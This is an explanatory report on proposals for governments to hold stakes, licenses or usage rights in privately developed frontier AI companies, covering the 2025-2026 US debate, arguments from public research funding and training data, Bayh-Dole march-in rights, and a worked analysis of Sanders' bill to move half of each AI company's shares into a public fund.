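# Government Stakes, Licensing and Shared Rights over Privately Developed Frontier AI Models

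## What would a public share or right in a private AI model be?

A public share or right in a private AI model is a legal arrangement that gives a government, or citizens through their government, some of the money from an AI system that a private company built, some control over it, or some use of it. Under different proposals, a government could hold shares in the company, forbid it to release a model without permission, or acquire a right to run the model on public business. Each would need its own legal basis, and having one would not give a government the others.

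Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. They write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, and the leading ones are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. Investors value these companies so highly that even a small stake in one would matter to a national budget. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) puts OpenAI's value in November at $1.25 trillion, so 1 percent of the company would be worth $12.5 billion. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, puts that company's expected value at $1.5 trillion.

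### What a frontier developer owns

A frontier developer's most distinctive asset is its model weights, the numbers that are adjusted repeatedly during training until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, and the original owner still has the original. Two parties cannot both have the whole of an oil field or a steel mill in this way.

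An AI developer owns more than its models' weights. It also owns the code that trains the models and delivers them to customers, and without that code a copy of the weights is hard to run well and harder to improve. Its contracts typically require staff to keep secrets and hand over their inventions, but do not stop them from leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that bar an employee from joining a competitor, so a buyer could acquire every asset of such a company and still lose the researchers who would have built the next model.

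Developers rent many of the computers they use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) used the company's stock market filing to put its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of money on hand. Anyone who took over the company would acquire both its access to scarce chips and its obligation to pay for them, whether or not customers come.

Someone who buys shares in an AI developer owns part of the company, but the company still owns the weights, the code and the contracts. A government with a 5 percent stake could not demand a copy of the model or run it for free, just as an airline's shareholders cannot fly without a ticket. It would receive dividends if the directors declared them, the sale price if it sold its shares, and part of anything left after creditors were paid if the company closed. Some shares also carry votes. A right to run the model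 would let the government use the technology but not profit from a rise in the share price.

An AI business may also have no shares of its own. Google's models belong to its parent company, Alphabet, so a stake in them is also a stake in a large advertising business. Humain, a company set up by Saudi Arabia's public wealth fund, became a significant minority shareholder in xAI when it invested $3 billion in February 2026. Nairametrics expects xAI's merger with SpaceX to turn that holding into SpaceX stock, which would make it in large part a stake in rockets and satellites.

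### Money, a say, or the technology

The proposals are easiest to compare by what the public would get.

Some of these shares or rights would bring in money. The simplest is a block of non-voting shares, which entitles its holder to dividends and to the proceeds of a sale. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, and it has value only if the shares rise above that price. A government can also take a cut of sales without owning anything. Under a January 2026 rule, the US Treasury receives part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, but the government holds no Nvidia shares in return. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* gives an estimate of 15 to 20 percent for the cut. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes that some critics of public stakes would simply tax the companies instead.

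Shares pay out slowly, if at all, when a company spends more than it earns. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a projection from OpenAI's internal documents, reported by The Information, of a $14 billion loss for 2026. A public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets for citizens, could not count on dividends from such a company. To pay households soon, it would have to sell some shares or hold other assets that yield cash.

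Other instruments give the public a say in decisions. Ordinary shares carry votes, and a large enough block may secure a seat on the board of directors. A golden share lets its holder veto specified decisions, regardless of how much of the company it represents. The US government has one in US Steel (Sen, *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*). An operating license gives control without ownership, because the developer may not train or release a model until an official body permits it.

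Votes and money need not travel together, and Anthropic's own share structure is a good illustration. The company applied to sell shares to the public with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out the five classes of stock it would have:

- Class T belongs to an independent trust. It carries no right to money, but it elects and removes the majority of the directors.
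- Class F gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, again with no right to money.
- Class E gives other employees votes on a few matters and no money.
- Class N, mainly for business partners, has no general vote.
- Class A, the only class on offer to the public, has one vote per share.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, all Class A shares together have the remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote. A government that bought 5 percent of them would cast about 2.5 percent of the general vote and have no say in choosing most of the directors. Even if it bought every Class A share, it would not control the company. But lawyers know how to write shares that give only money or only influence, and a government with enough bargaining power could ask for either.

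The remaining proposals concern the technology itself. The state could obtain a use license, which is a right to use something that another party owns. It could obtain a copy of the weights to run on its own machines, or computing time, which is a set number of hours on the company's computers for public research or services. An agency would need a license to use its copy legally, and if it had only the license, it would depend on the company to keep the service running.

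"License" has two meanings in this debate. An operating license is permission that a developer needs from the government. A use license is permission that the government or another user needs from the developer, who may grant it willingly or be compelled to by a law or contract. A drug company can need both kinds of permission, because the Food and Drug Administration must approve a pill before the company may sell it, and if another firm owns the patent, that firm must license it too. A call to "license frontier AI" could therefore mean a safety regime that gives the state no right to use a model, or a sharing regime that gives it no power to block one.

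A government can also create something close to an operating license without calling it one. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. Ziady (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that the White House asked OpenAI that same month to limit its GPT 5.6 model to a few government-approved partners.

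### One company under each instrument

Suppose that Larkfield, a fictional developer, has 1 billion shares at $1,000 each, making it worth $1 trillion. It sells one model and is about to release a stronger one that government scientists think is dangerous. Public hospitals want to use the model already on sale.

| Instrument | The state could | The state could not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the company in non-voting shares | Collect 5 percent of any dividend; sell the shares, worth $50 billion at today's price | Vote, stop the release, or run either model |
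| 5 percent in voting shares, with one board seat | Collect the same money; argue and vote against the release | Outvote the other owners and directors; take the weights |
| Golden share covering new releases | Veto the release | Veto decisions that the share's terms leave out; collect a large return |
| Operating license | Refuse or delay the release, or set safety conditions for it | Share in profits; use either model in hospitals |
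| Use license for the current model | Let hospitals use it for the purposes in the license | Stop the release; use the new model |
| Copy of the current weights, with a use license | Run the model on public computers even if Larkfield ends its service | Build a successor without the code, staff and chips |
| Computing time | Run public projects on Larkfield's machines for a fixed number of hours | Keep a copy; continue once the hours run out |

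Only the golden share and the operating license would reliably stop the release. The board seat is weaker because under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a director owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders, not to whoever nominated that director. The operating license can also bind every developer in the country, including those in which the state owns nothing, whereas a golden share applies to only one company. The shares are the better tool for a citizen who worries that a few investors will collect all the gains from AI, since neither the golden share nor the license would do much about that.

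The instruments also change differently over time. If Larkfield sells 250 million new shares to pay for data centers, the state's 50 million shares fall from 5 percent of the company to 4 percent. This dilution reduces the state's voting power, but it need not cost the state money. If the new shares sell at a fair price, the money they raise makes the company more valuable, and the state's shares are still worth $50 billion. A golden share keeps its veto throughout. The copy of the weights loses value fastest, because developers bring out new models several times a year. A right to today's model is worth little in a few years unless it also covers later ones.

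Nationalization transfers a whole company, or control over it, to the state, and would combine most of the items in the middle column in a single act. People in this debate often use the word for much less. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, applied it to a plan for a public fund to hold half of each large AI company. Trump distinguishes nationalization, which he has ruled out, from a minority stake, which he has left open.

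### The debate from August 2025 to December 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a government stake to Trump as early as the beginning of 2025, according to NOTUS reporting summarized in The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. In August 2025, the government set a precedent by taking just under 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. On April 6, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026), OpenAI published a policy paper that called for a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen. OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes its ideas as "early and exploratory". On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to move half the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund. Three days later, Trump told reporters that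 a partnership between the public and the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", though Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that the industry's supporters had far smaller stakes in mind, of 1 to 5 percent. On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5 percent stake for the government and wanted other developers to give the same. In an interview that TIME (2026) conducted on September 28 and published on October 1, Trump said no to nationalizing the leading developers but, when asked about taking shares in them, answered "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

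As of early December 2026, no agreement for a US government stake in a frontier developer was publicly known. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic, according to Stan. The government has bought into many other firms. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, a Wall Street Journal article from late October, counts 43 deals for shares or warrants since Trump's second term began, and the ones it describes are in chips, minerals, energy and quantum computing. On November 24 Trump mentioned Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, as another possibility, but said he had not raised the idea with the company. The law may partly explain the lack of a deal with a frontier developer. The Intel deal relied on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking, while a deal with the AI developers would probably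 need a new act of Congress, as Axios points out. Foreign investors do not have to wait for such an act, and a group from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's funding round in November.

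## Did public money help create AI, and does that give the public a claim?

Governments paid for much of the early research behind today's AI models but rarely asked for anything in return. No research grant therefore entitles the public to a share of OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who want such a share have to argue that it would be fair. They point to public spending on research, the human writing that developers train their models on, and places that share their oil revenue with residents.

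Joseph Blasi and Mariana Mazzucato are the best-known advocates of the argument from public spending. Blasi, who studies employee ownership at Rutgers University, told Reuters that companies build AI with public data, public research and public infrastructure, according to an article in the Hindustan Times. Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argued in her book *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments often make the earliest and riskiest investments in a technology, and that private investors arrive once the risk has fallen. Mazzucato (2026), in *The state is America’s biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it*, applies the idea to AI. In steps, the argument is:

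1. Taxpayers financed AI research when it was too risky for most private investors.
2. Those who bear the early risk of a venture should share in its rewards.
3. Private shareholders now stand to collect nearly all the rewards of AI.
4. The public should therefore have a share.

Sanders' bill to move half the stock of large AI companies into a public fund, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, starts from training data instead. Its opening findings amount to this:

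1. AI gets its economic value from humanity's books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations.
2. A few owners took that work without permission or payment.
3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it.
4. The wealth from AI must therefore benefit humanity.

The bill also cites Alaska's oil fund as a precedent, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* compares the proposed fund to Norway's. That comparison can be an argument of its own:

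1. Alaska and Norway share oil revenue with their citizens because the oil belonged to the public.
2. Human knowledge belongs to the public too, and AI companies extract value from it.
3. Governments should therefore share the revenue from AI in the same way.

### What governments paid for

The US Navy, through its Office of Naval Research, funded the first famous neural network, a program or machine that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed it and called it the perceptron. In July 1958 the Navy told reporters it expected the machine to cost $100,000. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the *Nature* paper that popularized backpropagation, a method that works backward from a network's errors to calculate how each connection should change. Developers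 still train their models this way. The three thanked the Office of Naval Research and a private foundation for financial support.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, also began with military money. The US Air Force paid for the project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst where Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton started working on it in the late 1970s. AI companies now use reinforcement learning to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems.

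Mazzucato's main example is speech recognition. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $15 million on its Speech Understanding Research program between 1971 and 1976. She credits the program with near-human recognition of a 1,000-word vocabulary. This is generous, because Harpy, the most successful of the systems, accepted only sentences that fitted a fixed grammar and took far longer to process a sentence than a person takes to say it.

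Canadian taxpayers also helped pay for early AI research. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, and Canadian public money supported his research during years when few companies cared about neural networks. Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in 2003 with support from the provincial government. If paying for early research gives the public a claim on AI companies, then Canadians have a claim on companies in San Francisco too.

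Private companies also contributed. Yann LeCun, working at AT&T's Bell Labs, developed networks that could read handwritten digits. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Private money has dominated since then. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) cites estimates that training the original transformer cost about $900, while training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $190 million. Federal agencies committed about $102 billion to basic and applied research in all fields in fiscal year 2023, according to *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing are nearly eight times as large, though they cover several years.

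The small size of the early grants does not by itself determine whether the public has a claim. A venture investor who supplies a company's first $100,000 may make a fortune, but that investor agrees to receive shares at the start, and later funding rounds dilute them. The Navy made no such agreement, and in 1958 there was no company that could have issued shares.

Blasi's point about infrastructure is weaker than the one about research. In ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, he said that the owners of AI get the internet and the backbone of the electrical system for free. But AI companies pay for electricity and network connections, and private companies own most of the American grid and the internet's long-distance cables. He would have a better case where regulators make households help pay for power lines that only a data center needs.

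### What the public received from earlier technologies

The public has usually benefited from publicly funded research by using what it produced. DARPA financed the internet's forerunner, and the National Science Foundation spent about $200 million on the successor network between 1986 and 1995, then shut down its backbone and left the traffic to commercial carriers. The government kept no shares and charges no royalty. In an essay published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, Mazzucato asks what Google would be without the DARPA-funded internet. Google would probably not exist, but its competitors and customers got the internet on the same terms.

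The government went further with GPS, the satellite navigation system. It still pays for the satellites and lets anyone use the civilian signal for free. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 that GPS had brought American businesses and their customers about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s. Some of that went to shareholders of companies that make receivers, and some went to drivers who took shorter routes.

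The public often pays for drugs twice, first by funding the research and then by buying the drugs. Ekaterina Cleary and colleagues found in 2018 that research financed by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had contributed to every one of the 210 new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved from 2010 to 2016. The NIH had spent more than $100 billion on this research, most of it on the biology that the drugs act on and little on the drugs themselves. Companies paid for most of the later development and charged as much as buyers would pay.

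Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is unusual because the government did collect some money. NIH scientists helped design the vaccine, and a federal agency committed about $955 million to its development, mostly for clinical trials. The government also bought hundreds of millions of doses. Moderna sold about $36 billion of the vaccine worldwide in 2021 and 2022. In December 2022 it paid the NIH $400 million, about 1 percent of those two years' sales, and agreed to royalties on later sales. The NIH had to share the $400 million with two research institutions. Paying for the trials would not have entitled the government to this money, but the NIH had a patent right to license because its scientists helped invent a technique used in the vaccine.

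### The Tesla and Solyndra loans

Mazzucato's favorite example of governments bargaining badly is a pair of federal energy loans. Tesla borrowed $465 million from the Department of Energy (DOE) to build the Model S. Solyndra, a solar panel maker, got a federal guarantee for a $535 million loan. Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011, and taxpayers lost more than $500 million, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015). The inspector general found that Solyndra had given the department misleading information and that officials had missed warning signs.

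The Tesla loan came with warrants that would have let the government buy about 3 million shares at roughly $7.50 each. The government could not use them before December 2018, and how many it could use then depended on how much of the loan was still outstanding. Tesla repaid the whole loan in May 2013, and the warrants expired. At the closing share price on the day of repayment, they would have brought a profit of about $248 million, according to Quartz's *Tesla’s loan payback deprives US of stock options worth $270 million*, which is about half of the Solyndra loss.

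Under the deal, the government would get shares only if Tesla stayed in debt, not only if it failed, as Mazzucato describes it. Her criticism still holds, since a successful company can usually borrow more cheaply elsewhere and repay early. Tesla's shares never closed above $194 in 2013, though she puts that year's price between $258 and $479. Even at the peak, the warrants would have yielded about $560 million, just enough to cover the loss on Solyndra. But by November 2021, a stock split had turned 3 million of the 2013 shares into 15 million, worth about $18 billion.

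The federal government has not lost heavily by lending to companies without taking shares in them. According to the Department of Energy's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary*, by September 30, 2025 the department's loan office had paid out $49.0 billion on all the loans it had made or guaranteed and collected $6.2 billion in interest. It put its actual and expected losses at $1.03 billion, about half of them from Solyndra. The interest is not profit, because the figure doesn't subtract what the Treasury paid to borrow the money.

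A government that wants a share of future gains can write one into the contract when it provides support. The CHIPS Act program, which funded chip factories, required companies that received more than $150 million to share profits above an agreed level, and it barred spending the grants on dividends or stock buybacks. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* describes reports that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer it has supported with public resources. Such agreements address Mazzucato's complaint only for future support.

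### Who owns a federally funded invention

For most American research grants, the government has already chosen its terms. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own what they invent with federal money. National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison* sets out the deadlines, and the procedure goes like this:

1. A researcher conceives an invention, or first makes it work, under a federal grant or contract.
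2. The researcher reports it to the university, which has two months to tell the agency that provided the money.
3. The university has up to two years to decide whether to keep title, meaning ownership. If it does, it must apply for a patent within a year and disclose the federal support in the application.
4. The government gets a free, permanent license to use the invention, or to have contractors use it on the government's behalf. It cannot pass this license on to others.
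5. The university may license the patent to companies. It must share the royalties with the inventors and spend the rest on research or education.

Google's first search method went through this procedure. Larry Page developed it at Stanford, partly with a National Science Foundation grant, and Stanford owned the patent. Google paid for its license partly with 1.8 million shares, which Stanford sold for $336 million, most of it in 2005. The government could have used the method for its own searches without paying, but received none of the $336 million.

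The act also gives the funding agency a march-in right, a power to make the owner license the invention to someone else. If the owner refuses, the agency can grant the license itself. GAO lists the four permitted grounds:

- The owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical use.
- The owner is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- The owner is not meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
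- A company with exclusive rights has broken, or never made, the required agreement to manufacture in the United States.

GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had ever used the march-in power, although outsiders had asked agencies to use it about a dozen times, mostly to lower drug prices. The best-known petitions concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that the University of California had developed with federal grants and that could cost an uninsured patient $178,000 a year. The health department refused, partly because the drug was already widely available and partly because it expected the patents to run out before the procedure could lower the price. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted guidance under which an excessive price could justify marching in. About 91 percent of 51,762 public comments supported the draft, but as of December 2025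 NIST had no date for finishing it.

Even a willing agency would often control too few of the patents. Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a law firm's summary of the GAO report, reports an estimate that as few as 18 of 883 drugs approved since 1985 are covered only by federally supported patents. For the other drugs, a competitor would still need licenses to the company's own patents.

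The same difficulty is greater with a frontier model. March-in rights apply to patents on inventions that the government helped to finance. The 1986 paper on backpropagation made the method public, and any patent from that period would have expired long ago. Developers protect their model weights mainly by keeping them secret. If an agency found an unexpired, federally funded patent on some training technique, marching in would let another company use the technique but would not give anyone a copy of the weights.

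### The government's new claim to patent income

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, said in September 2025 that taxpayers should get half of what universities earn from federally funded patents, as a business partner who provided all the money would. Zhang (2025), in *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*, reports that NIST soon afterward published a funding offer under which recipients might have to pay royalties or share revenue with the Commerce Department. In August, Lutnick had threatened to march in on Harvard's patents, in a letter accusing the university of breaking Bayh-Dole's rules. The administration was then waging a wider campaign against Harvard, so the threat is poor evidence of how an agency would normally use the power.

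The sums are small. American universities earned $3.6 billion from patents in 2023 and about a quarter less in 2024, according to Insight Into Academia's *Patent Proposal Could Undermine University Innovation, Experts Warn*. The government's half would have been about $1.35 billion in 2024. That would cover less than half a day of spending on Social Security, which Lutnick suggested the money would pay for.

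Defenders of Bayh-Dole answer that the public already gets a return through taxes. IPWatchdog's *Secretary Lutnick’s Royalty Grab* (2026) estimates that university patent licensing generates over $6 billion a year in federal tax revenue. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, points to about $33 billion a year from companies in university research parks. The higher figure is less useful because many of those companies would pay taxes wherever they rented offices. The lower figure also counts all the tax from this activity, although some of the workers and investors would otherwise have earned taxable income elsewhere. It is only about a seventh of the $42 billion that federal agencies gave universities for research in fiscal year 2023, so in cash terms alone, university research loses money for the Treasury with or without Lutnick's share.

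The better defense is that the research produces things people need. Liotta (2026) makes this argument in *Despite Trump Cabinet member’s claim, taxpayer-funded science pays dividends*. He is a chemist at Emory University who helped invent HIV drugs with federal support, and he credits the American program that supplies HIV treatment abroad with saving 26 million lives. He also argues that when the government kept the patents, before 1980, it licensed fewer than 5 percent of them to companies. This is weaker evidence against government ownership than it seems, because most of those patents came from defense contractors who could have kept them and chose not to, as the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out in 1996.

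Liotta had a stake in the system he defends, since Emory sold its royalties on one of these drugs for $525 million in 2005 and shared the money with him and the other inventors. Joseph Allen also has a stake, as head of the Bayh-Dole Coalition. Allen (2026) attacks the more ambitious idea that the federal government should run its research budget like a venture fund in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*. Both men still have a point about incentives, because a company deciding whether to develop a risky university patent will pay less for it, or pass it over, if half the royalties go to the government and the university raises its price to make up the difference.

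### Do taxes and cheaper products already repay the public?

The argument that taxes repay the public is stronger for AI than for university patents, because the amounts could be much larger. If AI companies become as profitable as their investors hope, they will pay corporate tax, their employees will pay income tax, and shareholders will owe tax when they sell. The public also benefits as customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers as lower prices and better products.

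Supporters of a public stake have two good replies. First, a company that spends more than it earns pays little or no corporate tax and can use its losses to reduce later tax bills, while its early shareholders may already be very rich on paper. Second, an average over half a century of innovation is weak evidence about a technology that might replace a large share of paid work, and a cheaper chatbot does not compensate someone who loses a salary to AI. However, these are reasons to tax AI companies or their owners more, and they would be equally good if the Navy had never funded Rosenblatt's research.

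Another objection is that the research was open to everyone. Any company could have read the backpropagation paper in 1986. Frontier developers differ from its other readers in what they added, mostly money, computers and skilled staff. And if using public research gave the public a claim on the user, the public would also have a claim on hospitals, banks and phone makers. Mazzucato could accept this. Her proposal for AI includes conditions on public funding and purchasing, and she would like public institutions to keep equity or licensing rights in what they finance. Those terms would apply to future grants, but applying them to past grants would mean charging for research that the government chose to give away.

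### Who is owed for the training data?

The argument from collective knowledge avoids some of these problems, because people who wrote novels or answered strangers' programming questions did not intend to give their work to AI companies. But it leaves open whether the companies owe the public or particular authors.

Furendal, a political philosopher at Stockholm University, separates works that people made deliberately from the data they leave behind by living online. His example of deliberate work is that of Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist whose carefully labeled fantasy pictures had an outsized influence on early image generators. Rutkowski could reasonably ask for a fee, and he could receive it through a licensing system without anyone else needing to own part of the AI company. American courts have treated the matter similarly. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could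 lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each pirated book. The ruling undercuts the bill's finding that AI companies have "essentially stolen" this work, at least as a general statement of law.

Licensing works badly for everyone else. Furendal points out that one person's browsing history or forum posts are worth practically nothing to a developer, and become valuable only when combined with data from millions of people. Those people also didn't make an informed bargain. Programmers had been answering questions on the website Stack Overflow since 2008. When the company sold AI developers access to their answers, it cited terms of service that most of the programmers had accepted before anyone talked about training data.

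A collective payment makes more sense than paying contributors individually, since tracing each contribution would cost more than it was worth. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* therefore proposes one kind of equity for people whose work trains the models and another for society as a whole. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a public trust that would gather data from the internet and license it to developers. Developers would pay for the data they use, which fits the complaint about unpaid data more closely than taking half of a company.

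But the people who wrote the text on the internet live all over the world. The findings in Sanders' bill call for AI wealth to benefit humanity, yet its payments would go only to people in the United States. Sanders expects the fund to hold about $7 trillion, which is roughly $20,000 for each American or about $850 for each person alive. Under the bill, a Kenyan journalist whose articles helped train a model would get nothing, though she has at least as good a claim as an American who never posted anything.

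One reply is that each government can tax only the companies within its reach, and that a partial remedy is better than none. Other countries could make their own demands. According to the Hindustan Times, the analyst Indranil Bandyopadhyay expects that some might do so before letting American AI companies into their markets. Congress could also set aside part of the fund for people abroad. Sanders' bill does not, although its argument from humanity's knowledge applies to them too.

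### How far does the comparison with oil go?

Alaska owned its oil before anyone pumped it. On becoming a state in 1959, it gained the right to choose about 103 million acres of federal land, including the area around Prudhoe Bay, where companies found oil in 1968. The next year they paid the state $900 million for drilling leases, and the legislature soon spent the money. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. The fund started with a deposit of $734,000 in 1977 and now holds $85 billion, according to ImpactAlpha. It pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

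Norway declared its continental shelf to be state property in 1963, six years before the first big discovery. It licensed companies to drill, taxed them heavily and set up a state oil company. Parliament created the oil fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The fund is now worth $2.1 trillion and pays for about a fifth of the national budget.

The clearest difference between AI and oil is that no American law made AI, or the writing it was trained on, public property before developers began work. Supporters of a public claim can reply that governments often create property rights. Nobody owned Norway's seabed until the state claimed it in 1963. Norway also changed the terms after companies had invested, adding a special tax on oil profits in 1975, when prices had soared. Blasi prefers to compare AI with land. He likens today's AI owners to colonists who held vast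 grants from the British king, and proposes an equivalent of the Homestead Act of 1862, which gave settlers land from the public domain. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with oil, because the government could give that land away only after claiming it, largely from Indigenous peoples.

Oil also differs from knowledge in ways that matter more than the date of a law. Training a model on a novel doesn't use up the novel the way pumping oil depletes a field. And the oil under Prudhoe Bay would exist whether or not anyone invested, so a government can take most of the profit, as Norway does at 78 percent, and still find companies willing to drill. A frontier model doesn't exist until someone pays to build it. A government that took as much of the profit from AI could expect fewer models, or models from other countries, unless AI proved so profitable that investors would accept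 what was left.

Some of the proposals do not depend on past public contributions to AI. Blasi wants public funds to borrow money and buy AI shares at the market price, although he would also tax the industry and ask companies to hand over stock options worth 1 percent of their equity each year. After weighing the claims about training data, Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most convincing when it rests on the risk that AI could give a few companies enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions. A government worried about that risk would choose measures by how well they limit power, regardless of whether public money helped develop backpropagation.

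## How would a law moving half of each AI company into a public fund work?

U.S. Senate bill S. 4825, which Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, would make each large AI company create as many new shares as it already has and give them to a federal fund for free. The design comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, a 2025 article in which law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz proposed that AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares instead of cash. The article does not name a percentage, but the professors did not envision the government getting a controlling interest.

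The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress. Sanders had no cosponsors when he released the text, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans are in control. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. But it is unusually detailed, and several of its problems would also affect a law that took only 5 percent of each company.

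### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI business. The U.S. Senate text counts four kinds of business:

- **Data centers** that develop or run AI models at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and have high-power racks or liquid cooling.
- **Computing equipment**, such as chips, computers and storage, for AI data centers or for training and running models at scale.
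- **AI services**, meaning the development, distribution or sale of a model that took at least 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion calculations) to train.
- **Advanced robotics**, meaning machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks with some independence from people.

These definitions cover far more than frontier developers. The 10^25 threshold applies only to AI services, so Nvidia would owe shares as a chipmaker. A company that resells another developer's model could owe half its shares even if it keeps only a few cents of each dollar it takes in. A bitcoin miner with a large liquid-cooled site might owe shares without ever running an AI model, because one of the data center tests concerns only power and cooling. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* also objects that the bill would probably reach beyond the industry's leaders.

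AI companies that also run other businesses would first have to separate them, so that the public got half of the AI business and none of the rest. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to complete these separations within 90 days of the law's passage. A separated AI company could not share directors or officers with a non-AI company, enter a joint venture with one, or have an owner with any other business. Microsoft and Amazon would apparently have to give up their holdings in OpenAI and Anthropic. Read literally, the rule might also bar pension funds from owning shares in AI companies, though Sanders surely doesn't intend that.

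Ninety days is a very short deadline. AT&T had almost two years to carry out its breakup, from the settlement in January 1982 to January 1984. Deciding which half of Google should get the search engine would also be hard, because a model now answers many of the queries. If Google missed the deadline, the tax would still be due, even though the separate company that owed it would not yet exist.

### How a company would pay in shares

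Larkfield, the fictional developer, has 1 billion shares at $1,000 each. Under the bill it would issue another 1 billion shares to the fund. Because no money would come in or go out, the company would still be worth $1 trillion, but it would have 2 billion shares worth $500 each. The private owners would keep their old shares, but these would be worth $500 billion instead of $1 trillion, a loss they would not take in an ordinary share sale at a fair price. They would lose more if investors thought the company was worth less with the government as half-owner.

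The company would have to issue the fund as many new shares of each class as already exist, whatever its charter says. This matters most where voting rights and financial rights are separate. Anthropic's independent trust holds Class T shares, which elect the majority of the company's directors. Anthropic would have to issue the same number of Class T shares to the fund, giving the fund and the trust equal votes. At another company, a founder with 60 percent of the votes would drop to 30 percent, against the fund's 50. The fund could expect to win most shareholder votes there, since many small shareholders never vote.

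### What later share sales would cost

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would have to give the fund matching shares whenever it later issued new ones. Otherwise the fund's stake would fall below half. Suppose Larkfield, now half owned by the fund, sells $10 billion of new shares to an investor. The investor will insist on shares worth $10 billion, and the fund must still own half of a company now worth $1,010 billion.

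| Owner | Before the sale | After a sale without matching | After a sale under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $500 billion | $500 billion | $505 billion |
| New investor | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Earlier private owners | $500 billion | $500 billion | $495 billion |
| Whole company | $1,000 billion | $1,010 billion | $1,010 billion |

Larkfield issues about 20.2 million shares to the investor and the same number to the fund, and the share price falls from $500 to $495. The earlier private owners lose $5 billion, and the fund gains that amount without contributing anything.

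They would therefore approve the sale only if they expected each dollar raised to add more than two dollars to the company's value, which is an unusually high return. If Larkfield spends the $10 billion on a data center that makes the company worth $20 billion more, the fund gets half of the increase, the new investor's shares are worth $10 billion, and the earlier owners gain nothing.

Borrowing would be cheaper for the private owners, because the fund gets no shares when a company takes out a loan. If Larkfield borrowed the $10 billion, its private owners would gain as soon as the data center was worth more than the debt and interest. The bill would therefore push AI companies toward debt, on top of their existing commitments to buy computing. It bars the fund from rescuing an insolvent AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money, and would be under more pressure to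 do so if every household expected a payment from the fund.

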